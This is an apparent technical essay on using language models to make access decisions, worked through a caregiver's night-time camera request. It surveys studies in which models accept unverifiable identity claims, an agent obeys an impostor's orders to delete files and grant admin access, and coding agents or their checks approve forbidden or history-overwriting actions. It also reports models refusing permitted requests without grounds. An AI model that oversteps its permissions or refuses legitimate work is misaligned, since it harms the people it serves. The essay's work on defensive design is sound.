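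None of these general studies tested a checklist like LACE's. An instruction such as "check whether the account is under review" tells a model what to look at, which "think step by step" does not. Without that instruction, a reasoning model might still overlook P4. This seems to me the best remaining argument for listing checks, but it needs to be tested.

### OpenAI's advice on prescribing steps

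OpenAI's advice also differs by type of model. Its *Prompt engineering* guide says its non-reasoning GPT models benefit from more explicit instructions on how to do a task. The Decoder reported that OpenAI recommended brief, high-level guidance for its earlier o-series reasoning models and warned against the phrase "think step by step", because the models already worked that way.

In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the outcome, the criteria for success, the rules for evidence and the shape of the output. It advises against step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters".

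In an authorisation decision, the model must consider every policy and must not treat a missing fact as confirmed. How it thinks about a possible fall matters less. A prompt for a reasoning model can therefore state the mandatory checks as requirements on the answer, such as a finding for each policy, and leave the rest of the reasoning to the model. For a small model without built-in reasoning, spelling out the steps is safer, given the results in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*.

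### Choosing the order of the steps

None of these studies varied the order of the steps, so the case for any particular order rests on how a model's earlier text affects what it writes next. If the model begins by describing an injured resident on the bedroom floor, that description may affect how it reads P2 and P4. It seems better to start with checks that can end the request, then settle which policy takes priority, and only then judge the emergency. This order resolves conflicts before the decision rather than in a review afterwards.

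If a rule engine has already handled the account, the camera and the hour, most of this list is unnecessary. The prompt then needs only LACE's third step, with one question about the emergency and the relevant evidence.

Cheng and colleagues also put up to ten requests into a single prompt to save time, but they measured the effect on speed, not on accuracy. I'd avoid this for sensitive requests, because the facts of one request could influence the ruling on another.

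### Putting the decision before or after the reasons

The evidence mostly favours putting the reasons first. GPT-4o-mini's refusals got worse without prior reasoning, and Qwen4-Max lost accuracy when it had to begin with the answer. LACE's format puts "decision" before "reason", so a model that writes nothing before the JSON could lose accuracy in the same way. The order of the fields should matter less for a reasoning model, which usually reasons before it starts the JSON.

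Examples in the prompt can suppress reasoning, as a bad format can. When Ariel and colleagues showed models five solved arithmetic problems with only the answers, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy dropped by 5.67 points compared with simply asking for the answer. Sample decisions in an authorisation prompt should probably include their reasons. The two examples without reasons in the study by Hemken and colleagues did help, but that prompt had already ruled out reasoning by demanding a one-word answer.

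The one good argument for deciding first applies to systems that use the model's probabilities. Software can read the probability that the model assigns to "allow" and grant access only above a threshold set by the relative harm of wrongly granting and wrongly refusing access. This works only if wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities than right ones.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested models that classified text as safe or unsafe. Reasoning before answering generally raised accuracy, but it could reduce how many unsafe texts a model caught when false alarms had to be rare. With the threshold set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of safe texts, one fine-tuned model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first. Reasoning had pushed its probabilities towards 0% or 100%, including when it was wrong. In one example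 from another model, the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned.

The same thing could happen with "allow" and "deny", although Chegini and colleagues didn't test access requests. A designer who needs a strict threshold could run the model both ways and combine the scores, which kept most of the benefits of each in their tests. Asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers is a poor substitute. At the 1% limit, stated confidence caught none of the unsafe texts in several of their datasets.

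### Fixing the output fields

Software has to extract the decision from the model's text, and this can fail often. Ariel and colleagues asked for answers inside a box, and one large model left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 short answers to arithmetic problems. Hemken and colleagues scored answers by looking for the words "allowed" and "denied". Llama 3, given no examples, scored below 50%, largely because it didn't produce usable output. In a real system, searching for "allowed" is also dangerous because it matches "not allowed".

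Fixed fields with a short list of permitted values avoid this mistake. Preet and colleagues required a JSON object, tried to repair malformed ones and asked the model again if the repair failed, up to three attempts in total. If the last attempt also failed, they counted the answer as wrong. An access system should deny the request or escalate it at that point.

They also read the last JSON object in the text instead of the first, because some prompts led models to write intermediate answers in the same format. This matters for any prompt that ends with a self-check, because if the model writes "allow", reviews its decision and then writes "deny", software that reads the first object will open the camera.

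LACE permits only two values, "allow" and "deny", so a model that can't determine whether there is an emergency still has to pick one. Adding "escalate" and a field for missing facts would let it report the problem. How often a model would use that option sensibly also needs testing.

### Giving each policy its own line

I know of no experiment that compares one line per policy with a single paragraph of reasons. The nearest evidence is the two-call version in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, where the checking model had to list every table and column a query touched before deciding. Removing the reasoning made that version worse, but the paper didn't test the list separately.

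The practical argument is stronger. A paragraph can skip a policy without anyone noticing, whereas software can count lines. For the request at 02:10, if the model had to handle all four policies itself and the household had made P3 an exception to P2, an answer might look like this:

```
{
  "P1": "does not apply: living room only, 08:00 to 20:00",
  "P2": "applies unless P3 permits access",
  "P3": "may apply: one fall alert, one unanswered call",
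  "P4": "cannot tell: account status not supplied",
  "missing": ["account status", "whether the resident is hurt"],
  "decision": "escalate"
}
```

Software can reject this answer if it has no line for a policy, or if the decision is "allow" while P4 still reads "cannot tell". It can't detect that a line is wrong.

The format also becomes unwieldy as the number of policies grows, and models can perform worse when policies are long. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, GPT-4o-mini's F1 fell from 0.81 with short policies to 0.63 with long ones when it decided in one step. Retrieving only the relevant policies shortens the prompt but may leave out the one that matters. When Hemken and colleagues selected the ten rules most similar to each request, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without examples was 57% with one retrieval method and 77% with another, compared with 78% with all the rules in the prompt. A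 household with four policies should include all four in the prompt.

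## Establishing who is asking and checking every policy

LACE's prompt starts by telling the model to verify the subject's identity. No language model can do this, because it receives only text, and an impostor can type the same text as a caregiver. Before the model runs, other software has to authenticate the account, look up its role and status, and include them in a record for the model. The model can only compare the subject in that record with the subject in each policy.

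Even this comparison requires the model to tell the record apart from the requester's own words. The sentences that LACE matches against its policies make this difficult. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user called Alice wants to read a confidential file on a mobile device in the evening. Nothing in such a sentence shows whether the login system or the requester supplied the name. A safer input for the caregiver's request has two parts:

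```
{
  "from_account_system": {
    "account": "c-17",
    "role": "approved caregiver for this household",
    "under_review": false
  },
  "from_requester": "I'm her caregiver. Her daughter said I could look."
}
```

The software fills in the first part from its own records and never copies anything into it from the second. The requester's message may still help by describing what is happening in the house, but it can't make anyone an approved caregiver. The daughter's permission counts only if the household's records contain it.

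### Identity claims made in conversation

Models tend to reject an unsupported claim of identity, but some accept it after a test that cannot verify it. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers, and none accepted this. They then asked each model to write questions that would distinguish a developer from an ordinary user. Claude declined because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote questions but concluded that good answers would show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 wrote a test, marked the answers themselves and accepted the user as a developer. The answers combined public information with detailed engineering explanations.

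Abbas and Xu report one outcome per model, so their study doesn't show how often this happens. When asked, Qwen and Mistral replied that the new status gave the user no extra access, and Llama still refused to reveal secrets. This is only partly reassuring, because the subject's identity often determines an authorisation decision.

In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an AI agent detected an impostor in a channel where it already knew its owner by checking the user ID on the chat platform Discord. In a new channel, the same agent relied on the display name and the tone of the messages, and it complied with the impostor's orders to shut down, delete files and hand over administrative access. Discord assigns the user ID, but users can change their display names. An authorisation prompt should therefore identify the subject only by attributes that the requester can't edit.

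A correctly labelled claim can also lose its label before it reaches the model. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave eleven models 40 risky actions, such as granting a contractor access to a dashboard, each with a note about its authorisation. One version of the note attributed the claim of authorisation to another program and marked it "unverified". The other stated only that the action was authorised. Llama 3.1 8B approved 5% of the actions with the first note and 60% with the second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash approved 6% and 98.5%, respectively.

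The second note also omitted the source of the claim, so the missing label may explain only part of the difference. On a separate set of 250 unsafe tool requests, Hu kept the source and removed only the label. Average approval rose from 62.9% to 73.5%, a smaller but still substantial effect.

The "unverified" label can be lost without an attacker removing it. When Hu had five models shorten such notes for storage, between 36% and 90% of the notes lost their unverified status, depending on the model. Keeping the label doesn't always prevent risky approvals either. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the risky actions without a note and 99% with a note marked "unverified". When instructed to reject unverified claims, some models also refused legitimate requests, while others still approved risky ones.

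Hu recommends attaching the verification status to each claim as structured data. Software can refuse to proceed if a field such as "under_review" is missing, but it is much harder to enforce such a check when the status is a sentence in a summary. Most of the models tested were small and old, but the precaution takes little effort.

### Chain-of-Authorization

Developers can also train a model to compare permissions before it answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, put the user's permission labels in the system prompt, the part of the input that the developer controls. Documents and tools have labels too. Let *U* be the set of labels the user holds, and let *Q*, *E* and *G* be the labels required by the question, the documents and the tools. The request is authorised if

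*Q* ∪ *E* ∪ *G* ⊆ *U*.

In words, the user must hold every label that the request requires. Before answering, the model writes three things: a resource review, which lists the labels required; an identity resolution, which states the labels the user holds; and a decision, which compares the two. As with any written steps, the answer then depends on this trace as well as on the input:

P(trace, answer | input) = P(trace | input) × P(answer | input, trace).

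Li and colleagues trained the models on three kinds of example. In matched examples, the user's labels cover the request, and the model answers. In mismatched examples, the user holds a valid label but not the one required, and the model refuses. In public examples, the user has no internal permissions, and the model also refuses.

Requests from users with the wrong permissions are harder for a model to judge than requests from users with none. The model can refuse a user who has only the public label without working out what the request needs, but if the user holds some other label, it has to identify the required label and determine that the user lacks it. This is the case with the caregiver, who may watch the living room during the day but is asking to watch the bedroom at night.

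SudoLM, an earlier method that relies only on labels in the system prompt, shows how much harder this is. Li and colleagues tested both methods on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber-security, where a user might be cleared for one subject but ask about another. The table shows the share of unauthorised requests that succeeded when users made no attempt to trick the model.

| Model | SudoLM, wrong label | SudoLM, public label | Chain-of-Authorization, wrong label | Chain-of-Authorization, public label |
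|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 3.67% | 0.14% | 6.54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.64% | 9.25% | 0.14% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.50% | 17.82% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues report rejection rates of nearly 100% for both kinds of unauthorised user across all five of their datasets, although the smallest model let through 6.54% of public requests. Attempts to persuade the models, for example by citing an authority, made little difference.

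For authorised users, the training changed accuracy on tool calls by less than one point compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but lowered accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge by between 3 and 10 points.

These are strong results for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Other small models trained on roles have done much worse, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 8B granted 25.8% of unauthorised requests, and one version of Gemma 3 4B granted half of them.

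For a camera, though, ordinary software already solves this problem. Once the labels are known, one line of code can check whether one set contains another. The training is more useful for knowledge stored in the model itself, where no record lists the permission each question requires. The method also assumes that the user's labels are correct, and it doesn't test fuzzy conditions or policies that override each other.

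### Policies and facts missing from the prompt

A model can't apply a policy it never receives, and LACE's two best embedding models had a matching accuracy of only 86%. The other two scored 79% and 70%. If every failed match led to a wrong decision, a model that was right 86% of the time with the correct policies would be right 74% of the time with retrieval (0.86 × 0.86), which is what Qwen-plus scored. The same calculation predicts 76% for DeepSeek-V3, but it scored 86%, so it probably decided many requests correctly without the right policies.

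The mix of requests may have made this easier. Let *r* be the share of requests in the class that the paper's precision *P* and recall *R* refer to. Then

1 − accuracy = *r*(*R*/*P* + 1 − 2*R*).

DeepSeek-V3's decision-only results give *r* ≈ 0.27, so about 73% of the requests had the same correct answer. A program that always gave that answer would score about 0.73, almost as high as Qwen-plus with retrieval. If the common answer was "deny", a model could score well by denying whenever no retrieved policy seemed to fit. In a household where most requests are legitimate, the same approach would block a lot of people.

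A household with hundreds of policies may have to retrieve a subset for each prompt. It can still include bans that cover everyone, such as P4, in every prompt, regardless of how closely they resemble the request.

Sometimes a model has the policy but lacks a fact needed to apply it. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe a user asking an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, called "Team Reference Sheet", is restricted to managers and human resources staff, but neither its name nor the folder listing shows this. Across 60 cases of this general kind, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each carried out the forbidden action in 54 to 59 cases.

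Better reasoning would not have helped much, because Wu and Gong had deliberately withheld the facts. A separate checking program that had them was right 93% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a filter that examined only the content. Wu and Gong say the 93% was achieved under favourable conditions, since the program had a complete map of the invented organisation. The account status that P4 depends on is hidden in the same way.

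### Skipped policies and missed exceptions

Models also overlook rules that are in the prompt. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 816 problems based on 95 real rules about airline baggage fees, US taxes and NBA player transactions. The basketball problems are the closest to authorisation, because the model has to decide whether the rules allow a transaction. Without a worked example, OpenAI's o1-preview applied about 50% of the relevant rules to the easiest of these problems and 42% to the hardest.

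Much newer models still miss rules on harder tests. In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 200 rules, along with questions that each depended on five of them. No model cited more than 73% of the relevant rules. MiniMax-M2.7 cited 84.8% when the prompt contained only the five relevant rules, and 58.5% when it contained all 200.

Even among answers that cited all five rules, 66% misapplied at least one. Models did worst on rules with exceptions, and questions about which rule took priority had the lowest average score, 28 out of 100. Yu and colleagues deliberately made the rules complicated and switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so a reasoning model with four short policies should do considerably better.

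*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents that could search files and run code. GPT-6.1-Sol did best, scoring 55.3 out of 100 overall and 59.3 on software policies, the topic nearest to access control. The score multiplies the correctness of the answer by a mark for the reasoning, so the share of correct answers is higher than these scores. The test included no Anthropic model.

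The effect of the number of rules is probably the most useful result for someone writing a prompt. The average across the 11 models fell from 76.5 on tasks with at most three rules to 23.6 on tasks with 14 or more. Yuan and colleagues traced GPT-6.1-Sol's failures to the first decisive mistake and found that 54.9% came from choosing the wrong rules even though the relevant evidence was available. Using a rule engine to settle policies in advance, where possible, leaves fewer that the model can miss.

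Exceptions to exceptions are particularly difficult, and the household has one: only the resident may view the bedroom camera, unless there is an emergency, unless the caregiver's account is under review. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules of this form with an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right. The other seven were all false denies, and when each was run ten more times, all 70 answers were wrong.

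They then tried a prompt that told the model to consider each exemption independently. False denies fell from seven to four, but the model now made 20 false allows, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. Anyone who adds "remember the emergency exception" to a camera prompt should therefore test the new prompt on requests with no emergency.

By April, the model available under the same name made only about one error in the 68 cases with the original prompt. Simpson, Kozak and Doake reported this improvement even though they work for a company that makes a rule engine and their paper argues for using one. The weakness they found may be largely gone in current models. Their result about the prompt is a more lasting warning, because an instruction that corrects one type of error can easily cause the other.

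### How errors accumulate over many checks

If a model gets each check right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* checks right with probability *p*ⁿ. Ten checks at 98% each give

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

With ten policies, about one request in five or six has at least one mistake in its checks. With four, the model gets every check right on 92% of requests. To get all ten right 98% of the time, it would need to be 99.8% accurate on each.

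The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since misreading one word in a request can spoil several checks at once. However much they overlap, the chance of getting all ten right must lie between 80%, if no two errors ever fall on the same request, and 98%, if all ten checks always fail together.

A wrong check doesn't always produce a wrong decision. If the model misreads the hours in P1, the decision on a request for the bedroom doesn't change, because P1 covers only the living room. Which errors matter depends on how the system combines the results.

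### Choosing a combining rule

Suppose a deny always wins, and the model has an independent 2% chance of wrongly applying each of ten bans. It will deny about 18% of the requests it should allow. If an allow always wins instead, and the model has the same chance of wrongly applying each of ten permissions, it will allow about 18% of the requests it should deny. The combining rule therefore helps determine whether a long list of policies produces mostly false denies or mostly false allows.

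If the prompt contains no combining rule, the model has to resolve any conflict between policies itself, and its rationale may not mention the conflict. To prevent this, LACE checks for conflicts when the household adds a policy. In one example, one policy lets a family member use the multimedia devices on Mondays, but another bans the same person from controlling the television on weekdays. The two conflict because Monday is a weekday and a television is a multimedia device. LACE gives the policies to a solver, a program that looks for situations in which both apply. The solver can find this conflict only if its input links televisions to multimedia devices.

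For the household, the combining rule changes the decision in two of the three situations below. The table treats P2 as a ban on everyone except the resident.

| Combining rule | Emergency, account in good standing | Emergency, account under review | No emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deny always wins | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| An allow always wins | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| P4 overrides P3, and P3 overrides P2 | Allow | Deny | Deny |

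If an allow always overrides a deny, P3 works for the bedroom, but a caregiver whose account is under review can also get in during an emergency. The household probably meant the third option, which can be stated in two sentences: "Accounts under review never have access. Otherwise, the emergency policy overrides the bedroom policy, and anything that no policy permits is denied."

Putting this rule into code is safer than leaving the model to apply it. The model can label each policy "permits", "forbids", "does not apply" or "cannot tell", and a short program then combines the labels in the stated order. The model can still get a label wrong, but the program now resolves conflicts between policies, so they are no longer resolved unnoticed in the middle of the model's text.

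### Identity, P1, P2 and P4 at 02:10

A rule engine can handle this whole part of the caregiver's case. If the household instead uses a model for all four policies, the checks should go as follows.

The account system authenticates account c-17 and supplies its role, which is approved caregiver for this household. The model uses that role and ignores any other role the requester claims. If the account system supplies no role, the model should report that the subject is unknown, even if the message is convincing and gives the resident's name and medical history. People who are not approved caregivers can also know those details.

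**P4.** The status field shows whether the account is under review. If it is, the program denies the request, even in an emergency. If the status is missing, the finding is "cannot tell", and the program escalates the request.

**P1** covers a different room and hour from those in the request, so the finding is "does not apply". P1 only grants a permission, but a model could easily misread it as limiting caregivers to daytime access and write "forbids". If a deny always overrides a permit, this mistake would block the caregiver even in an emergency.

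**P2.** The subject is not the resident, so the finding is "forbids". This is not yet a denial, because the household's combining rule allows P3 to override it.

If the account is in good standing, the decision now depends on whether one fall alert and one unanswered call amount to an emergency under P3's fuzzy condition.

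## Judging vague conditions such as "emergency"

In LACE's third step, the model must judge conditions such as "emergency", but neither Cheng and colleagues nor the household in P3 defines the word.

### Three reasons a condition can be fuzzy

A condition can be hard to apply because a word is vague, a fact is missing, or nobody has stated what the rule is for.

"Emergency" is a vague word. Two relatives could agree that one fall alert came in and one phone call went unanswered, and still disagree about whether that is an emergency. They need a definition of the word, since more information about the alert and the call might not settle the disagreement.

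Even if an emergency is defined as a fall alert followed by two unanswered calls, the model may still not know how many calls anyone has made. The remedy is to check the phone log, since a better definition would not supply that number.

The purpose of P3 is also unclear. The household wrote "any camera", perhaps with the kitchen and hall in mind. The household may want caregivers to check for a minute whether the resident is hurt, or to keep watching until help arrives. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives a standard legal example of a contested word, "vehicle", which may or may not cover an ambulance under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The answer depends on why the town wanted the ban, so a dictionary doesn't help much. Only the policy's owner can answer a question like that, preferably before anyone makes a request.

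Models are unreliable at even the simplest part of deciding which remedy a condition needs. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models whether each of 832 conditions could be settled by a fixed check or needed judgement. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. On conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, their agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the rules for a working credit agent, all four leaned towards treating judgement calls as fixed checks. GPT-4o did so for 71% of the judgement calls and Claude Opus for 29%, though there were only 24 such calls.

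One of those rules forbids the agent from setting a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The agent fills in this field itself, so the field's value doesn't prove that the customer consented, even though the rule looks like a database check. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later made this type of error on 92% of the judgement calls. With four policies, a person can do the sorting in a few minutes.

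### Misread consent

The most direct evidence from practice comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which describes an early version of the automated check that Anthropic has since made the default in its coding agent. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the check had let through, it found that in most cases the model had recognised the danger but had wrongly taken something the user said as consent to the action.

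In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the model accepted this as permission to overwrite the code's recorded history. In another, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the model treated that as approval for the new one.

The prompt already included instructions against this. Under those instructions, a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tried further changes to the prompt and found none that helped more than it hurt. It doesn't list those changes or give the number of misses it examined. If the misses all came from its test set of 52 real cases, of which the check missed 17%, there were only about nine.

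The caregiver's message, "Her daughter said I could look," could lead to the same mistake. Even if the household's records confirm that she said this, the daughter may have meant only the living room, or a single afternoon. A model could classify a bedroom camera as intrusive and still treat her remark as permission to view it. Preventing this error requires a record of which cameras the daughter meant, and for what times, rather than an instruction to take privacy more seriously.

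### A test with deliberately ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the same product in April with 128 requests that left the limits of the user's permission unclear. The requests covered four routine jobs, such as cancelling old computing tasks, and varied in three ways:

- **Specificity** had four levels, from an explicit order to cancel a task to a remark that it "could use attention".
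- **Scope** also had four, from one named task to a range of tickets that matched several tasks, some of them belonging to other people.
- **Risk** had two, a development system and a shared production system.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of the 142 that went beyond the user's permission, 115 went ahead, a miss rate of 81.0%. Only 91 of the 142 reached the model that makes the judgement, which missed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of 69 permitted actions (31.9%).

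Vaguer wording had no clear effect on the miss rate. Higher risk lowered it, but the product became more cautious without getting better at telling forbidden actions from permitted ones. It blocked 25% of forbidden actions on production systems, compared with 12% on development systems, but it also blocked 35% of permitted actions, compared with 9%. A request for a bedroom camera at night could also make a model more cautious but no more accurate.

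The 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected real cases in which an agent had overstepped while trying to help, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their figure also includes the actions the model never judged. It measures how the product handled hard cases and gives little indication of how often such cases occur.

Some of the "misses" are also debatable. In the broadest requests, the user asked about "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs", but the answer key still permitted only the user's own. A person could easily have read such a request as covering other people's jobs too.

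### Stating the missing rule

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three coding agents (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The agents' automated checks approved 54% to 93% of the forbidden actions. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

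Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating whose objects the agent could change and in which part of the system. When the three products judged the same actions again, their miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The share of permitted actions they blocked also fell, from 42%, 29% and 10% to 2% or 3%. Stronger models didn't have this effect. Two of the products missed slightly more with a stronger model. The third missed less only because the stronger model refused to answer, which the product treats as a block.

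In a separate comparison, nine models judged the actions with different amounts of information. The table gives the share of forbidden actions they approved.

| Information given to the model | Rule unstated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and the agent's commands | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus what the commands returned | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus current facts about each target, such as its owner | 59% | 1% |

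Extra facts didn't help until the model had a rule to apply to them, and a rule could be just as useless without the facts. When a command identified a task only by its number, stating the rule left the miss rate at 60%, because the model had no information about who owned the task. Adding the earlier results, which showed the owner, cut the rate to 4%. Depending on the condition, a prompt therefore needs to state a rule for a vague word, supply a missing fact, or do both.

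This may also explain why Anthropic's prompt changes failed. Those changes seem to have been about how the model should interpret the user's words, whereas Yang and colleagues supplied what the user had left out. But Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so every sentence was complete and correct. A household would have to write its rules without an answer key, and the study didn't test partial or mistaken rules.

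Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found a similar improvement from adding examples of what a rule does and doesn't cover. He tested 23 models on one-sentence rules against actions such as permanently deleting data, then added the examples. With them, all 23 models detected more violations, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 21 raised fewer false alarms. One model, Jev 1.14, detected 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%.

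Three strong models did about as well when ordinary paragraphs replaced the lists of examples, so the content seems to matter more than the format. Beno works for a company that sells this kind of check. Language models wrote and labelled the test cases. Beno acknowledges that the labels follow the fuller rules, so some of the "misses" under the short rules may be reasonable narrower readings.

### Whether a judgement survives rewording

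If a model can apply "emergency" reliably without a definition, its answer shouldn't depend on how someone phrases the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this with similar words in *Prompting from the bench*, using 138 insurance disputes that each depended on the ordinary meaning of a term. In one, a policy covers a car's "accessories" and an accident damages a navigation device inside the car. They asked 15 models whether the insurance covered each loss, using nine versions of the question. Some versions reversed the order of "yes or no", some asked whether the person was *not* covered, and others offered options A and B.

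Across 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave the same ruling in all nine versions only nine times. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but it gave the same ruling in all nine versions on only five of the 138 disputes, and in at least eight versions on 68.

Some versions of the question would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that someone is not covered. Even without the four most disruptive versions, the models were consistent on only a third of the items. They also matched human opinion only moderately. About 30 people had judged each dispute. With the best version of the question, GPT-4 predicted the majority view 83% of the time, after the researchers had used the human answers to set its threshold. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time.

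These numbers are probably much too pessimistic for current models. Many of the 15 models were small, several had no training in following instructions, and all had to answer without reasoning first. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the leading models are less sensitive than smaller ones to the framing of legal questions, although they still sometimes give implausible answers when they have to choose yes or no. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five recent models kept the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded moral scenarios. Ten scenarios is a very small sample, but the models showed nothing like the earlier instability.

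Prompt wording hardly affects how strong models score on questions with one right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested three prompt formats on 1,037 questions from the US law school entrance exam, and Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0% with each. Vague terms are harder to judge because several answers may be defensible.

For the same reason, a consistent answer isn't necessarily the household's answer. A model that calls every unanswered fall alert an emergency is consistent, but it applies one reading of P3 and its output doesn't show that others exist. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* raises this objection to judges who ask a chatbot what a word means, because doing so assumes there is one correct answer.

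### Replacing the word with criteria

The household can avoid most of this by replacing "emergency" with conditions that someone could observe. A draft might require all three of these:

- **E1.** A fall, smoke or medical sensor in the home has sent an alert in the last 30 minutes.
- **E2.** Since the alert, the resident has missed two calls made at least two minutes apart.
- **E3.** Nothing in the day's records gives an ordinary explanation for the alert, such as a sensor test or a fault.

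Software can check E1 and E2, so only E3 needs the model. Before using the draft, the household can ask three relatives to judge some realistic cases. If they disagree about a case, the wording needs more work. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) similarly measures how vague a policy is by how much several people disagree about whether it permits or prohibits each case. When a model was asked to rate the ambiguity directly, its ratings did not separate policies designed to produce agreement from those designed to produce disagreement.

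For each criterion, the model should cite the fact that supports its finding. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect permissions, found that in 22% of the failures it analysed, the model refused because the resource seemed sensitive, without referring to any permission. In another 12%, the model claimed that an authorisation was missing when nothing in its input indicated this. Software can reject a citation that doesn't match any entry in the records, but it can't tell whether a matching entry supports the finding.

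The model also needs to be able to answer "cannot tell" for each criterion, because agents seem quite willing to guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same research group, tested agents on instructions that left the action, its target or its possible damage unclear. When agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time if the target was clear, but 8.6% of the time with the vaguest targets.

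The agents asked more questions as the target became less clear. As the user's intention became vaguer, they also asked more at first, but they asked fewer at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which of two files the user means, while a vague intention doesn't. "Is this an emergency?" is vague in the same way, whereas "Has anyone called a second time?" is easy to ask and answer.

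Giving the model an explicit way to ask the user may also help. The same small OpenAI model asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs in one coding tool and 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues think a built-in way to ask may explain the difference, but they didn't test this separately.

The household must then decide in advance what each answer triggers. Count "not met" as 0, "cannot tell" as ½ and "met" as 1. Since an emergency requires all three criteria, the overall finding is the lowest value:

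emergency = min(*E*₁, *E*₂, *E*₃).

A single "not met" therefore decides the outcome, and a single "cannot tell" rules out a finding of "met". Code should apply this rule, as it should the combining rule, because a model may reach the right finding and then fail to act on it. The check in OpenAI's Codex rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one of the runs by Yang and colleagues, with the rules stated, it gave 76 of 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always noting that the action was small or reversible.

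### P3 at 02:10, with and without criteria

Suppose first that the prompt contains P3 as the household wrote it. The alert and the unanswered call can each be read two ways, so a model could conclude that there is or isn't an emergency and give a sensible rationale consistent with P3 in either case. If the family later dislikes the decision, they can't identify which step went wrong.

Now suppose the household uses the criteria, and has decided what follows from each result:

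| Finding | What happens |
|---|---|
| Met | Software calls the family's named contact, who decides. If nobody answers within five minutes, the caregiver may view the bedroom for two minutes. |
| Cannot tell | Software gets the missing fact if it can. Otherwise it calls the contact. If nobody answers, the camera stays off and the caregiver calls the emergency services. |
| Not met | Software denies the request and tells the caregiver which criterion failed. |

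The sensor log shows a fall alert at 02:04, so E1 is met. The phone log shows one unanswered call at 02:07, which leaves E2 at "cannot tell". Software can settle E2 by calling again. The resident misses the second call at 02:11, so E2 is now met.

The model receives only E3 and the day's records. They include a note from the afternoon that the sensor had come off the wall and a caregiver had put it back. The model's answer might be:

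```
{
  "criterion": "E3",
  "finding": "cannot tell",
  "evidence": "note at 16:30: fall sensor came off the wall, put back",
  "missing": "whether the sensor is still in place"
}
```

The contact gets a call with a specific question instead of a general request to approve access. If the records had contained no such note, the model would have listed the records it searched and answered "met". The model could still misjudge the note, but its mistake would be in one line that the family can check.

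### Whether criteria bring back rigidity

Criteria seem to bring back the rigidity that the model was meant to avoid. If the caregiver hears a cry and then silence while on the phone with the resident, but no sensor has fired, E1 fails and software denies the request. Lawmakers leave some words open to avoid this. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) notes that terms such as "reasonable" are meant to give courts discretion, and argues that nobody can break them down into well-defined factors.

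E1 to E3 don't need to be a complete definition, though this is a good objection to treating them as one. The household only has to specify when the camera may open without anyone's approval, and can add a broader rule for everything else: "If anything else suggests serious danger, call the contact." The model can then use its judgement on the cry, but only to call the contact, never to open the camera by itself. The contact will get more calls as a result, some of them about nothing.

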